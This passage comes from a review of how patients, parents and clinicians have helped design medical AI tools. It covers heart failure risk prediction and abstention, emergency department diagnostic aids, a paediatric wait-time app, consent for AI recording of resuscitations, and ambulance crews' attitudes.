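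The system also needs a limit on what it may decide when suggesting next steps. "Call your heart failure nurse tomorrow" is fairly safe advice, whereas "double your water tablets tonight" is a treatment decision. The simplest solution is to tie each risk category to one step from a short list that clinicians have approved.

### When the model should stay silent

Both groups wanted the tool to abstain when it could not make a reliable prediction. An invented patient shows why this matters.

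Marta is 31 and arrives breathless five weeks after giving birth. The model has learned from 20,000 earlier patients, whose average age was 77. Only a dozen were women under 40, and none had recently been pregnant. Marta's blood pressure and kidney function are normal, which is associated with low risk in older patients, and her youth lowers the estimate further. The model calculates a 2% risk, and Marta reads on the screen that she can probably go home. But she may have peripartum cardiomyopathy, a form of heart failure that begins around childbirth and can worsen quickly. The model produces a figure for any complete set of inputs, and Marta can't tell from the figure whether it is based on thousands of similar patients or none.

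The simplest of several checks a developer could add is for missing or old data. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026) suggests showing users when important information is missing or outdated. That wouldn't help Marta, whose data are complete and recent.

Another check measures how closely a patient resembles those in the training data. The tool could abstain if the patient differs more from her nearest matches than 99% of earlier patients differ from theirs. Marta's age would probably make it abstain. The check might miss a 43-year-old woman with the same disease if the model has no input for recent pregnancy.

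A developer could also train several versions of the model on different samples of the data and compare their predictions. If the versions put Marta's risk at 2%, 3%, 11% and 24%, the tool should abstain. But all the versions could agree and still be wrong, because their data has the same gap. The DataTools4Heart plans include "uncertainty-aware aggregation", according to *A European Health Data Toolbox for Enhancing Cardiology Data Interoperability*, a report on CORDIS, the EU's research website. This combines what models learn at different hospitals, but would not by itself make the tool withhold a prediction for an individual patient.

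Making these checks stricter leaves more patients without a prediction, and those patients won't be a random sample. A tool might give no prediction for 4% of patients over 60 and half of those under 40 because its training data included so few young people. Withholding a prediction is still safer for Marta than a false "low risk", but the developers should report how often the tool does this for each group and collect more data for the groups where it happens often.

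Abstention also has different effects when patients use the tool. A doctor who sees a blank field can carry on without it, but Marta might take a missing estimate as good news. The tool would have to explain that its data include too few patients like her to estimate her risk, and make sure a clinician knows it gave no estimate.

### Explanations and emotional safeguards

Participants wanted explanations in layers, so that patients could decide how much to learn about their results. This would in effect let each patient set her own boundary on what the tool shows her. The first screen might give the result and the next step, the second the main reasons, and the third the technical detail. The developer would also have to store the patient's choice and apply it outside the tool. Otherwise, a patient who declined to see her risk of death could find it in her discharge letter.

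The tool's reasons need careful wording because common explanation methods show which inputs raised or lowered the estimate, but not what causes the illness. If the tool lists "three hospital admissions last year" as a reason for high risk, a patient could wrongly conclude that avoiding hospital would make her safer.

Because the prediction concerned their own risk of death, participants also built emotional safeguards into the design, which set a boundary on how the system treats a distressed person. For example, the tool could ask for permission before showing anything about survival, with a member of staff available. It would have to ask every patient, ideally before calculating the result, because asking only those with bad results would reveal that their results were bad.

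### How much the two groups' agreement proves

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues stress that two groups working independently produced similar designs. This suggests that the ideas were not just the preferences of one dominant participant. It is much weaker evidence that heart failure patients in general want the same things, because both groups had taken the same course and followed the same programme.

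If patients want abstention so strongly that nine in ten groups would ask for it unprompted, two groups would both ask for it 81% of the time. The chance is the same if hardly any patients would think of it themselves but nine in ten groups adopt the idea after a course or activity introduces it. Agreement between the two groups therefore does not help distinguish these explanations.

The shared framework, FUTURE-AI, could explain some requests more easily than others. Abstention is close to its robustness principle, and layered explanation is close to its explainability principle. Karim Lekadir, who co-wrote the pilot study, also led the group that wrote the FUTURE-AI guideline. The change to a patient-facing tool is harder to attribute to the framework because it contradicted the project's starting point, although people asked to design their ideal tool will naturally design one for themselves.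 The emotional safeguards have the best independent support, because they match none of the six principles directly and the Grenoble patient partners raised a similar concern about frightening information in a project on a different technology.

The analysis adds some uncertainty because the researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, developing themes from recordings and other material through their own interpretation. Two designs can fit the theme "emotional safeguards" and still differ over whether the tool should ever mention death. For a stronger test, researchers could give one group a course without the FUTURE-AI principles, or ask new patients to choose between the designs after hearing their drawbacks. All 11 participants were patients, so the clinicians who would have to act on the designs still need to scrutinize them.

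### Whether the designs reached the model

The plan to feed the designs back into the project had not yet been carried out when the pilot was published. Participants warned that one workshop is not enough, and that funding and rules often stop patients' ideas from reaching the final tool. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues therefore call for established ways to bring patient input into development.

Some of the requests would be much easier to adopt than others. Developers can change the wording, the layers of explanation and most emotional safeguards without altering the model. Abstention needs additional checks around the model. The whole-person inputs need new data and retraining, and a patient-facing tool would require changing the project's purpose. The interface changes probably have the best chance of being adopted, because participants in earlier AI projects nearly always influenced the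 interface and seldom the model.

If DataTools4Heart is the parent project, its public descriptions show how much the tool's purpose would have to change, though they may predate the workshop. Vall d'Hebron's *Case 3*, a Barcelona hospital's account of sharing the acute heart failure model, lists professionals, researchers and companies as users, but not patients. HDR UK, a British health data body, carries a description of the score as a possible aid in choosing between admission and home care, and in optimising the use of healthcare resources. A patient who reads that she can go home might reasonably want to know whether that result was based only on her safety or also on the shortage of beds.

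### The AI4HF working groups

AI4HF, a four-year EU project that began in June 2023, also uses FUTURE-AI and has involved more people, more often, in developing AI for heart failure. European Heart Network's *First AI4HF workshop with EHN patient consultants held in Brussels* (2023) reports that fourteen patients from five countries attended the project's first patient workshop. The organisers acknowledged that one day could not capture all the patients' ideas.

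The project then set up working groups in the Netherlands, Spain, the Czech Republic, Tanzania and Peru, each with six to eight patients and six to eight health professionals. The European Society of Cardiology reports that these groups wanted a tool that adapts to the individual, not just another calculator of the risk of hospitalisation or death. This supports the pilot's whole-person inputs and next steps, although the confirmation is not fully independent because of the common framework. The patients also wanted AI4HF to identify the best treatment plan for them, even though neither patients nor staff yet trusted health AI to an acceptable level.

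The working groups improved on the pilot by including clinicians and meeting repeatedly rather than for only one workshop. But their main role was to judge whether the project's materials and tools suited local conditions. In the third round, under way in mid-2025, they commented on the first version of the risk tool, including its visual design, its effect on conversations between patients and clinicians, and possible sources of bias. They were mostly consulted, whereas the pilot's participants could redefine the tool.

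AI4HF had a clearer process for turning meetings into software. By November 2024, it had collected 122 requirements, ranked those of users and shown mock-ups to patients and professionals, according to CORDIS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Personalised Risk Assessment in Chronic Heart Failure*. Cabrita, Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Participatory Research and Literature Review to Identify Social and Ethical Requirements*, describe a similar process for ethical boundaries in heart failure AI. They combined published research with an online workshop of patient representatives, clinicians and ethical and legal experts, and reduced the results to 25 requirements. They translated these into software specifications where possible and used the rest as guidelines for introducing the system. A patient advisor could later use such a list to check which requirements the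 finished tool meets.

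## Emergency patients and staff design aids to diagnosis in separate workshops

The heart failure patients designed their tool without a clinician to tell them whether an emergency department could run it. A project led by the University of Michigan, and funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) from 2018 to 2024, worked with both patients and staff, but in separate workshops. It aimed to prevent missed and wrong diagnoses in emergency departments. The workshop protocol, *Identifying Interventions to Improve Diagnostic Safety in Emergency Departments* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2024), cites a conservative estimate of about 7 million such errors a year in the US, nearly half of them potentially harmful.

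*Designing Patient-Centered Interventions for Emergency Care* (Seo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports what patients and caregivers (the relatives or friends who come with them) wanted. *Designing Health Care Provider–Centered Emergency Department Interventions* (Seo, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the same for physicians and nurses. The patients' three favourite ideas can all work without AI, while the staff's two favourites were both AI tools. Because the groups saw different ideas, this difference is weaker evidence about their attitudes to AI than it looks.

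### How the workshops ran

The patient workshops were for adults who had visited an emergency department in the previous six weeks. The researchers recruited mainly through one university hospital's adult and children's departments, and contacted more than 150 people to get 36 participants, 23 patients and 13 caregivers. In the waiting room they mostly approached patients at triage levels 3 to 5, where 1 is critical and 5 is non-urgent, to avoid disrupting care. *Real-Time Electronic Patient Portal Use Among Emergency Department Patients* (Turer, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.28 million US visits, 23% of which were level 1 or 2. The workshops therefore probably included too few of the patients most likely to get worse while they wait.

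Each of the eight sessions lasted about two hours and had three to five participants. Participants first wrote down one major problem from their visit and marked where it happened on a timeline of emergency care. The researchers then presented ten ideas as three-panel storyboards. They left the technical details vague and opened each discussion with a question about the need behind the idea. Participants ranked their top three, and each group chose one idea and spent 25 to 30 minutes redesigning it.

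Nine physicians and eight nurses, with 2 to 31 years of experience, took part in the staff workshops. They came from two large organisations in the Midwest. The six sessions lasted up to two hours each, and four were online. Physicians and nurses met separately, in groups of three or four according to the paper's text, although its list of participants shows five groups of three and one of two. Staff discussed and ranked nine storyboards. Each person then redesigned one or two favourites or invented something new, and the group combined this work into a single design.

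The researchers created all 19 storyboards after interviewing 8 patients and caregivers and 17 staff. For the staff sessions, three researchers and two medical experts cut more than 80 initial ideas to nine. Participants could change designs considerably, but mostly only those that others had presented to them. The workshops therefore fall between the modes that Delgado and colleagues call inclusion and collaboration.

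Researchers labelled passages in the transcripts of the first three sessions with codes, then applied these codes to the remaining transcripts, adding new ones where necessary. They then grouped similar codes into broader themes, a technique called affinity diagramming, and used sketches and field notes as supporting material. Apart from the patients' votes, the results are mostly themes, and the papers usually attribute a request to "some" or "many" participants without giving a number.

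### From a question to a "Nurse Help" button

Patients liked the idea of a wearable monitor for the waiting room best. The researchers first asked whether people had worried about getting worse while they waited and being unable to tell staff. In the storyboard, a device tracked a patient's heart rate and blood oxygen and alerted staff if the patient needed immediate help.

Participants answered with their own experiences. One had sat in a hallway for hours and got a room only after passing out. Another pointed out that someone having a stroke cannot get up and walk to the front desk.

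They then began to change the device. Many wanted it to track pain and detect falls, functions they borrowed from less popular storyboards. One participant drew it with a "Nurse Help" button on the side. The original device only measured patients, so the button would add a way for them to report something the sensors miss.

A developer could turn the sketch into a requirement such as "a patient can call a nurse at any time, whatever the device's readings". The requirement mentions readings because some participants feared that staff would trust a normal reading over a patient who said she felt worse. AHRQ's *Overview of Patient Safety Learning Laboratory (PSLL) Projects* offers some support for listening to patients. Another of these laboratories monitored 50 cancer outpatients, and their answers to weekly questions, combined with their health records, predicted trouble more reliably than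 their Fitbits did. A waiting-room monitor might do better than the Fitbits, however, because wearing a device for an evening is easier than wearing and charging one for months.

The requirement still doesn't specify who answers the call or how quickly. If 40 people in a waiting room wore the device and each set off one false alarm every four hours, staff would get ten false alarms an hour. Participants worried that busy staff would ignore the alerts. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, a project that standardised alarm limits, trained staff and added new alarm technology cut notifications by 21% and improved the response to alarms by 59%, according to AHRQ. The hospital made several changes at once, so fewer alarms may explain only part of the improved response.

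### What each group asked for

Whether an idea needs AI often depends on how a developer builds it. The table covers the favourites and some other requests.

| Group | Idea | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Wearable monitor (25 of 36 put it in their top three) | None for alerts at fixed limits; some to predict deterioration |
| Patients | Video consultation with a specialist (22) | None |
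| Patients | Video link to an absent caregiver (21) | None |
| Patients | Explanations of medical terms and test results | None for a glossary; needed for a chatbot that answers freely |
| Staff | Suggested diagnoses based on symptoms, history and tests (top two) | Needed |
| Staff | Colour-coded dashboard of patients' risk (top two) | Needed, though a fixed formula could run a simple version |
| Staff | Team meeting before a high-risk patient goes home (third) | None for the meeting; possibly some to select patients |
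| Staff | Timeline of the visit, visible to staff and patients (fourth) | None |
| Staff | One-page history drawn from several hospitals | None to collect records; useful to summarise them |
| Staff | Automatic question about pain after medication | None |

The patients' preferences were clear, given that the average idea gets about 11 votes when 36 people each choose three of ten. Some of their needs are easy to meet. Many patients didn't understand what would happen next, and a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin addressed the same problem with a "patient journey map" that covers triage, diagnosis and discharge. AHRQ doesn't mention AI in its description of the map.

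Ideas that relied on robots or AI were unpopular with patients, who doubted that a machine would understand a request or judge their condition and wanted sympathy from a person. Those doubts may be out of date, since conversational AI has improved greatly, but the wish for human sympathy depends less on what the technology can do. Still, the Boston patients' high ratings of ED GOAL-AI suggest that people may react differently to a working system than to a drawing of one.

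The two groups also considered AI in different roles. Patients mainly saw robots, chatbots or automated callers doing jobs that staff might otherwise do, while staff saw tools that would advise them and leave them in charge. Neither group judged the other's favourite ideas, and patients might well have liked software that helped their doctor consider a missed diagnosis. To compare attitudes properly, researchers would have to show both groups the same storyboards.

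Staff attached conditions to their approval. One physician said the same urine result means something completely different depending on the patient's ultrasound, so a tool that interprets each result separately would mislead. Staff wanted thorough testing before they used any AI tool, and some suggested using such tools in training so that clinicians would learn to work with them without losing their own skills. Nurses thought the software's list of suggested diagnoses would also make it easier to ask a physician why their conclusion differed from it.

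### Where the requests agree and conflict

Both groups wanted staff to reassess how urgent each case is as patients' conditions change. One patient was willing to let someone sicker go first if the monitor showed their own condition was stable. Both groups also wanted patients to know the next step in their care and to have easier ways to report symptoms. In one staff example, a nurse records a dose of fentanyl at noon, and 20 minutes later the patient gets a question about the pain on a tablet computer.

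Patients and staff disagreed more about live information. Staff expected a timeline of the visit to reassure patients, and one physician thought it would counter the complaint that the emergency department "didn't do anything". Patients were divided, because a high heart rate on a screen can frighten someone who doesn't know what it means. Patients suggested that staff see the numbers while patients see only whether their vital signs are in the normal range. They also wanted each patient to be able to choose full, partial or no information.

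US law limits designers' control over when patients see their medical information. Since 2021, under a rule of the 21st Century Cures Act, most test results and notes reach patients through an online portal as soon as they enter the health record. Turer and colleagues found that patients viewed test results during 14.1% of visits and clinical notes during 2.5%. Among White patients, 15.7% viewed results, compared with 8.1% of Black patients. Requiring a clinician to confirm information before patients see it would therefore conflict with current practice.

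Patients could still set their own level of detail on a waiting-room device. The hospital and its lawyers would have to decide the default level, and whether an AI tool's suggested diagnoses should enter the record before a clinician has reviewed them. Neither patients nor staff are reported to have asked for patients to see these suggestions. Patients already feared that their own internet searches would give them misleading diagnoses, so the cautious choice is to keep unreviewed suggestions off their screens.

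Involving patients in diagnosis raises the question of who may correct the record. One physician said that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis would give patients "an opportunity to correct you". In the earlier interviews, patients had complained about errors in physicians' notes. Neither paper specifies what should happen after a patient objects. One workable rule would let patients add corrections under their own names and require a clinician to respond before discharge, but allow only clinicians to change the diagnosis. Physicians and the hospital's records managers would have to agree to it. The rule would matter more if the hospital adopted the staff's favourite tool, because software that draws on the notes can make wrong suggestions based on uncorrected errors.

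The two groups disagreed most directly about second opinions, although neither knew it. One mother believed a second opinion could have led to her son's diagnosis five days earlier. Staff, however, disliked a storyboard in which a second clinician assesses a complex case before seeing the first diagnosis. They thought this would slow care and make patients repeat their story.

The time needed to catch each error depends heavily on which patients get the second assessment. Suppose the assessment takes ten minutes and catches half of all errors. At the estimated error rate of 5%, it would catch one error in every 40 patients, which is 400 minutes of clinicians' time per error caught. Among complex patients with an error rate of 20%, that would fall to 100 minutes. The department's clinical leaders would need local error rates to decide which patients should get the assessment. A less demanding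 option is the "Diagnostic Timeout" from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a pocket card and app that prompt a clinician to reconsider an uncertain diagnosis. Clinicians received it well, according to AHRQ.

Other patient requests would also take up staff time. Someone has to answer the help button, and Seo and colleagues suspect that the video consultation was popular partly because participants assumed a specialist would be free. Only managers who control staffing can decide whether one would be.

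One patient wanted the monitor's data to be available as evidence if staff neglected a person in distress. Staff never discussed this because the monitor wasn't among their storyboards. Staff might accept the use of such records to find delays but object to their use in disciplinary cases. Management and staff representatives would need to agree on who may read the data, and for what purpose, before any patient wears the monitor.

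Both groups wanted some work left to people. Patients wanted human reassurance and an emergency physician present whenever they spoke with a remote specialist. Staff insisted that clinicians continue to make their own assessments. Together, these requests would let software raise an alarm or suggest a diagnosis but require a clinician to examine the patient and take responsibility for the conclusion.

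### What separate rooms gain and lose

Seo and colleagues' protocol says that nurses and physicians met separately so that differences in power wouldn't affect what people said. The staff study also describes nurses' reluctance to raise possible errors with physicians. Seo and colleagues don't give a specific reason for separating patients from staff, but the same argument applies. Patients spoke bluntly about nurses who hadn't believed them and doctors who had dismissed them. That is harder to say in front of a nurse from the same hospital, particularly for someone who may need its emergency department again. There was no mixed group for comparison, so nobody can tell how much participants would have held back in one.

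The drawback of separate workshops is that patients and staff did not have to negotiate with each other. A nurse in the patients' session could have asked who would answer the button during a busy night shift. The mother could have told the physicians about those five days. Ambulance crews were also absent, although one storyboard had them wearing smart glasses and sending live video of the patient to the hospital.

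When patients and staff never meet, the researchers make the trade-offs between their requests. Under the protocol, the researchers would combine the findings from both groups, build simple prototypes, test them with patients and staff, and revise them. Testing would give participants another chance to object, but only after the researchers had decided whose request to follow.

Teams can combine separate and joint sessions, as experience-based co-design does. The Michigan team could have added one joint session on a few conflicts, such as second opinions and the help button. The researchers could have presented the patients' complaints anonymously to keep much of the candour of the separate sessions.

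### Ideas without a working system

*Who Is in the Room?*, apparently citing the patient workshops, says co-design revealed needs that technical approaches alone would probably miss. The claim is right about technical approaches, but ordinary interviews had already shown that patients felt forgotten in the waiting room. The workshops mainly added details that a developer needs, such as the button and the simplified display.

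Neither group tried a working system, which both papers list as a limitation because participants could only imagine how each idea would behave. AHRQ's *Improving Diagnosis in Emergency and Acute Care* includes tests in real emergency departments among the project's three aims but lists no test results. It also calls the designs "prototypes", whereas the papers describe storyboards and sketches. The protocol appeared in June 2024, while the workshops were still in preparation, and the grant ended the next month, which probably left little funded time for testing. No follow-up test appears to have been published by early December 2026.

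Enthusiasm in a workshop is also a poor guide to later use. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in August 2026, describes a hospital pilot of SHAKED, a system for emergency clinicians that is broadly similar to the staff's favourite idea. The hospital introduced it safely, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks.

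## Parents and children: a waiting-time app and AI recording of resuscitation

The Michigan ideas apparently got no further than storyboards and sketches, but a children's hospital in Toronto built an app after interviewing parents and now offers it to every family in its emergency department. Children there may be too young, ill or frightened to answer questions, so designers usually ask a parent to answer on the child's behalf. Parents can describe the wait from experience, but they are in a weaker position to decide whether a hospital may train AI on a video of their child's resuscitation, the emergency treatment given when breathing or the heart is failing.

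### How parents and nurses shaped the app

*Creating a Parent-Informed Pediatric Emergency Department Wait Time App* (Litwin, Mohabir and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 64 parents and five triage nurses at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in the summer of 2023. The first 40 parents talked about waiting in the emergency department and in places such as airports and restaurants. Most of them also ranked eight cards, each with a piece of information the app could show, such as the number of children ahead. The other 24 parents tried mock-ups on a tablet. In interviews of five to ten minutes, the nurses mainly confirmed which questions parents asked most often.

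Parents felt anxious and forgotten, and some were embarrassed to ask for news. In SickKids Foundation's *Why Do the Emergency Departments Need AI?*, Devin Singh, an emergency physician and co-author of the study, says one father was afraid to go to the toilet in case his child lost their place. The team therefore designed the app to show each family a predicted wait and the child's place in the queue. They also planned a map of the steps in a visit, which staff and parents made together, and health information matched to the child's symptoms.

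Parents who tried the mock-ups asked for a sound to alert them when their child was next, a way to message staff, and access from home so that they could choose when to come. Litwin and colleagues do not say which of these requests made it into the finished app. They do report that parents and nurses disagreed about whether the app should show how long a family had been waiting. Nurses wanted an objective figure to point to when parents complained. Parents found this unnecessary and even offensive, since they knew how long they had waited. A team that had asked only nurses would probably have included the feature.

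The app first showed everyone the longest current wait. The developers then added machine learning, which predicts each child's wait from data about the patient and the department. The software also uses words in the triage notes, such as "fever", to choose which health information to show. More than 7,000 parents had used the app by February 2025. Patients have also told Singh that they want to know what comes from AI and what comes from a person. He says in the University of Toronto's *'We're improving patient safety'* that his company labels its algorithms' messages accordingly.

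Litwin and colleagues conclude that the app has given families the control and certainty they lacked, but they report no data on how accurate the predictions are, how anxious parents feel or how many families leave. Singh also has a commercial interest as chief executive of Hero AI, which makes SickKids' patient app and is co-owned by the hospital.

The interviews also missed the parents whose children are most at risk from a wait. The team excluded parents of unstable or acutely ill children. It interviewed only on weekdays, and none of the parents had yet waited two hours. All but one of the interviews were in English, although 13 of the 64 parents preferred another language. Litwin and colleagues suspect that parents facing longer waits would have reported the same frustrations more strongly. But a parent who has waited nine hours on a winter night also has to decide whether to go home,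 which is a separate problem from frustration.

### False reassurance and leaving early

A predicted wait gives parents a hint of how ill staff think their child is, because the sickest children go first. Litwin and colleagues note that some parents consider leaving after a long wait because they assume doctors would have seen a true emergency sooner. One parent they interviewed did not want to wait 12 hours only for a doctor to recommend Tylenol. An app that shows a five-hour wait beside advice on treating a fever could persuade such a parent to leave, even if it never states that the child is well. In *Factors Associated With Leaving-Without-Being-Seen in Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, Nihira, Ihara and colleagues (2024) stress that children cannot seek care on their own. A child who gets worse at home depends on a parent to notice and bring the child back.

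Litwin and colleagues describe no feature of the app that guards against false reassurance or early departure. The hospital has some safeguards outside the app. On its web page for families, *Coming to Emergency*, SickKids asks them to tell the triage nurse if their child's condition changes and to let staff know before leaving. Hero AI's software can also alert staff when a high-risk child has waited too long. These alerts help a child whose records already show the risk, but not one who looked well at triage and has since gone home.

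Designers in Melbourne tested warnings for the waiting-room screen. Walker, Potter and colleagues (2022), in *Visualising Emergency Department Wait Times*, showed paper designs to patients, families and staff at three hospitals and revised them after each round. The messages included "If you feel worse, tell your triage nurse immediately" and "If you want to leave, tell us first". All participants understood the messages, but this doesn't show they would act on them. Staff worried that patients would be angry to see others classed as more urgent, but patients found this reassuring, and the team kept that information in the design.

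The Melbourne prediction model was accurate to within about 20 to 40 minutes. Participants preferred a single expected time with a margin, such as "3.15, give or take 30 minutes", to a range. But Walker and colleagues did not test what people do when the wait exceeds the prediction, possibly by hours. In CTV News' *Toronto parents 'extremely frustrated' by 11-hour ER wait at SickKids*, a couple with a six-month-old son recall being told to expect a wait of about four hours, but they saw a doctor after about 11. That estimate may not have come from the app, but a sudden arrival of sicker patients would make the app's predictions too short as well. The designers expected a family's queue number to fall as a sign of progress, but it would rise from third to fifth if two ambulances brought sicker children.

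Developers can make the prediction more cautious. *Dissatisfaction-considered waiting time prediction for outpatients with interpretable machine learning* describes a method that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. In a simple version, each minute of underestimate counts *k* times as much as a minute of overestimate. The best time to display, *q*, is then the one for which

P(wait ≤ *q*) = *k*/(*k* + 1).

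If *k* is 1, the app shows the median wait, which half of families will exceed. If *k* is 4, it shows a time that only one family in five will exceed. But this more cautious figure might be four hours instead of two and a half, and some families may go home if they see it. Parents could help the hospital decide whether underestimating or overestimating the wait is worse.

Other Canadian hospitals have made different choices. Sunnybrook, another Toronto hospital, warns on its web page *Emergency Department wait times* that its predictions are "in no way a guarantee". According to the Montreal Children's Hospital's *Triage*, staff there do not give waiting times at all, because patients' priority may change.

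SickKids could compare how many children left without being seen, and how many of those came back sicker, before and after it introduced the app. Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Displaying emergency patient estimated wait times*, 51 of 52 consumers said they would continue to seek care during a prolonged wait, but continuing to seek care could include going to another hospital.

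### One recording, several uses

A wrong waiting time mostly causes harm within hours or days, but a video of a resuscitation can affect a child years later. In the position paper *Who Is in the Room?*, Alexandre De Masi and three colleagues in Geneva discuss AI systems that record audio and video of children's emergencies. They argue from published research and offer their proposals as directions for gradual improvement, not as conditions that hospitals must meet before using the technology.

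Parents watching their child being resuscitated cannot properly consider a consent form, and the staff who could explain it are busy with the child. Hospitals sometimes defer consent until after an emergency, but De Masi and colleagues point out that people accept this most readily for low-risk treatments that cannot wait, which are quite different from continuous filming of identifiable people.

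Even a calm parent could not sensibly consent to a recording with a single yes, because the same video can serve several purposes. Suppose a three-year-old's heart stops and the hospital records the treatment. Software can use the video to document when the team gave each drug, and the hospital could then delete it. The team might watch it together a few days later to debrief. If the hospital also uses it for training, staff who never met the family may watch it for years.

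Model development goes further, because engineers, perhaps at a company, copy the video into a dataset and use it to adjust a model's weights. If the parents later change their minds, the hospital can delete the video, but its effect on the weights remains unless the developers retrain the model without it. A parent might agree to recording for documentation and debriefing but refuse model development.

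### Asking the family within 48 hours

De Masi and colleagues propose to spread consent over time:

1. The hospital starts recording on its own authority during the emergency.
2. Within 48 hours, a digital interface contacts the family and explains each possible use of the footage.
3. The family allows or restricts each use separately, including debriefing, team training and the development of algorithms.
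4. The most restrictive setting applies to each use until the family actively allows it.
5. Families and clinicians can change or withdraw their permission later.

The default for families who don't reply could decide what happens to most of the recordings. Suppose a hospital contacts 100 families and 40 reply, 30 of whom allow model development. The restrictive default would give developers 30 recordings. Counting silence as permission would give them 90, including 60 from families who never made a decision. However, the 30 recordings may be unrepresentative, because parents who struggle with the language or whose child died may be less likely to reply. The model would then learn less from failed resuscitations.

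Two days after a resuscitation, the child may still be on a ventilator or may have died, and the proposal has no separate timetable for bereaved families. A message about algorithms could be deeply unwelcome then. Parents' answers may also change. *Providing immediate neonatal care and resuscitation at birth beside the mother*, a study of parents' views, calls for research on how those views develop with more time to reflect. A hospital could use the first 48 hours only to tell the family that a recording exists, ideally through a nurse they know, and ask for decisions some weeks later. The restrictive default would apply in the meantime, so the recording would not be used in ways the family might refuse.

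However, it would delay the staff's debriefing, which is one of the uses that need permission. The team could not review its own work until the family replied, and by then memories would have faded. This conflicts with another of the paper's positions, that the team should be able to review footage by default. The hospital could treat the team's own debriefing as part of the child's care and ask permission for all other uses. It would also need to apply each choice across its separate systems for records, training and quality control, which De Masi and colleagues acknowledge is technically difficult.

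### Who controls the footage

De Masi and colleagues want clinicians to control the recordings and review them as a team. Under their proposal, managers could not automatically use the recordings to measure performance, and nobody could pass them to outside companies or train AI on them without separate consent. Parents would still have a way to see the footage.

This is partly because people behave differently when watched. The paper cites a study in which hospital staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour under observation and 1.48 times otherwise. A model trained on recordings may therefore learn how teams act in front of a camera. The example also counts in favor of observation, since patients benefit from cleaner hands. But during a resuscitation, observation may do harm if staff avoid an unusual but correct decision because they fear how it will look on video.

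The best argument against leaving control to each team is that some problems are visible only across many recordings. Suppose the same avoidable delay occurs in one resuscitation in ten, and each team reviews six a year. In any year, about 53% of teams would not see the delay, and another 35% would see it once and could easily mistake it for bad luck. Someone reviewing 60 recordings from across the hospital would expect to find six cases. Teams might also choose not to share their worst moments.

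Staff who have tried video review tend to value it. *Impact of the Neonatal Resuscitation Video Review program for neonatal staff* reports that all 11 nurses and 11 doctors interviewed were positive about reviewing real resuscitations. Some feared being judged by colleagues but thought the educational benefit outweighed this concern. A hospital could perhaps get much of the wider benefit by pooling only the times of key actions, without faces or voices, and asking the team for a video when a pattern in those times needs explaining.

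Parents may accept more recording than ethicists expect. In *Mothers' acceptability of using novel technology with video and audio recording*, most of 21 mothers whose newborns had needed resuscitation were comfortable with video and trusted that the information would stay confidential. But their trust in a system meant to improve newborn care is not permission to train a commercial product on the recordings.

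De Masi and colleagues also want researchers to report emotional effects as a main outcome, alongside technical performance. They suggest measuring clinicians' stress and sense of surveillance, parents' distress and sense of control, and how teams communicate with and without recording. Under these measures, a system that documents every drug correctly could still score poorly if staff stopped speaking frankly to each other or comforting the parents.

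### How far parents can speak for a child

The paper also argues that children have rights of their own in these recordings and are not merely sources of data. The three-year-old may discover at eighteen that a company trained AI on the footage without giving them a chance to object. De Masi and colleagues want the bodies that govern such systems to include parents, specialists in children's ethics and, where appropriate, young people. They also want storage rules that take account of the child's whole life.

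Parents usually know best what frightens or comforts their child, but they also have their own interests. A parent in the waiting room wants relief from uncertainty, and a parent in a resuscitation video may want to keep their grief private. Parents may find it hard to say no because they are grateful to the team or worry that refusing could affect their child's care.

Older children can often answer for themselves. Thirteen of the 64 children in the waiting-room study were at least 11, but Litwin and colleagues report interviews only with parents. SickKids has asked young people about another idea, in which AI would order tests before a doctor sees the child. Singh told SickKids Foundation that parents loved the prospect of a shorter wait, but that members of the hospital's AI Youth Council were sceptical and asked about the tests, their privacy and what would happen if someone hacked the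 system. Singh gives no numbers, and young people who join an AI council are probably not typical patients. Still, parents' enthusiasm does not show that their children agree.

A three-year-old cannot say what she will want as an adult. One reasonable approach is to let parents decide about uses the hospital can later undo, such as showing a video in training, and to set a stricter standard for uses it cannot undo, such as developing a model. Before development begins, the hospital could require developers to remove faces and voices where possible, and rule out commercial use.

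It could also ask the patient for her own permission when she turns eighteen, but she might then learn from a letter about the recording that she nearly died. This is a reason to delete identifiable video once it has served its purpose, rather than keep it until she is an adult.

Children also have an interest in better resuscitation, and the three-year-old may have survived partly because staff learned from earlier recordings. If every family refused further use of their recordings, later patients could lose that benefit. Weighing the interests of recorded children against those of future patients is a lot to ask of one family in the week after an emergency, but a governing body that includes parents and young people could do it.

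## Ambulance crews and trauma teams: whether AI should recommend treatment

In an ambulance or a trauma room, the patient may be unconscious and relatives absent or in shock, so researchers who design AI for these places have worked mainly with the professionals. In two recent projects, those professionals differed over one ethical boundary, whether the software may tell them what to do. Ambulance crews resisted anything that read like a diagnosis, while most physicians at a children's trauma centre wanted recommendations. In an experiment, clinicians made more correct decisions with information and recommendations than with no AI. It is much less certain that they did better than with information alone.

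### What ambulance crews accepted and resisted

Zhang and colleagues involved 26 paramedics and emergency medical technicians (EMTs, who have less training than paramedics) in a 2026 design study. Ten took part in four workshops, and 16 individually evaluated wireframes (bare outlines of a program's screens). The crews welcomed software that looks up treatment protocols, drafts records, summarises a patient's history or recognises medications. They resisted outputs that read as diagnoses, constant error monitoring, and speaking with the AI in front of patients.

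Interviews with other crews suggest reasons for these reactions. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) asked 25 US ambulance clinicians what an AI assistant should do and what it should never do. Nineteen worried about accuracy, including made-up statements, and 15 expected the software to distract them or add to their work. Eleven feared losing professional control, and one paramedic said that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around".

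Crews also know that the information they receive can be wrong. Nineteen crew members compared the route from caller to dispatcher to ambulance to a game of telephone, in which the message changes as people pass it on. One EMT had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Software that recommended treatment during the drive would rely on the same reports, and a better model would not correct their errors.

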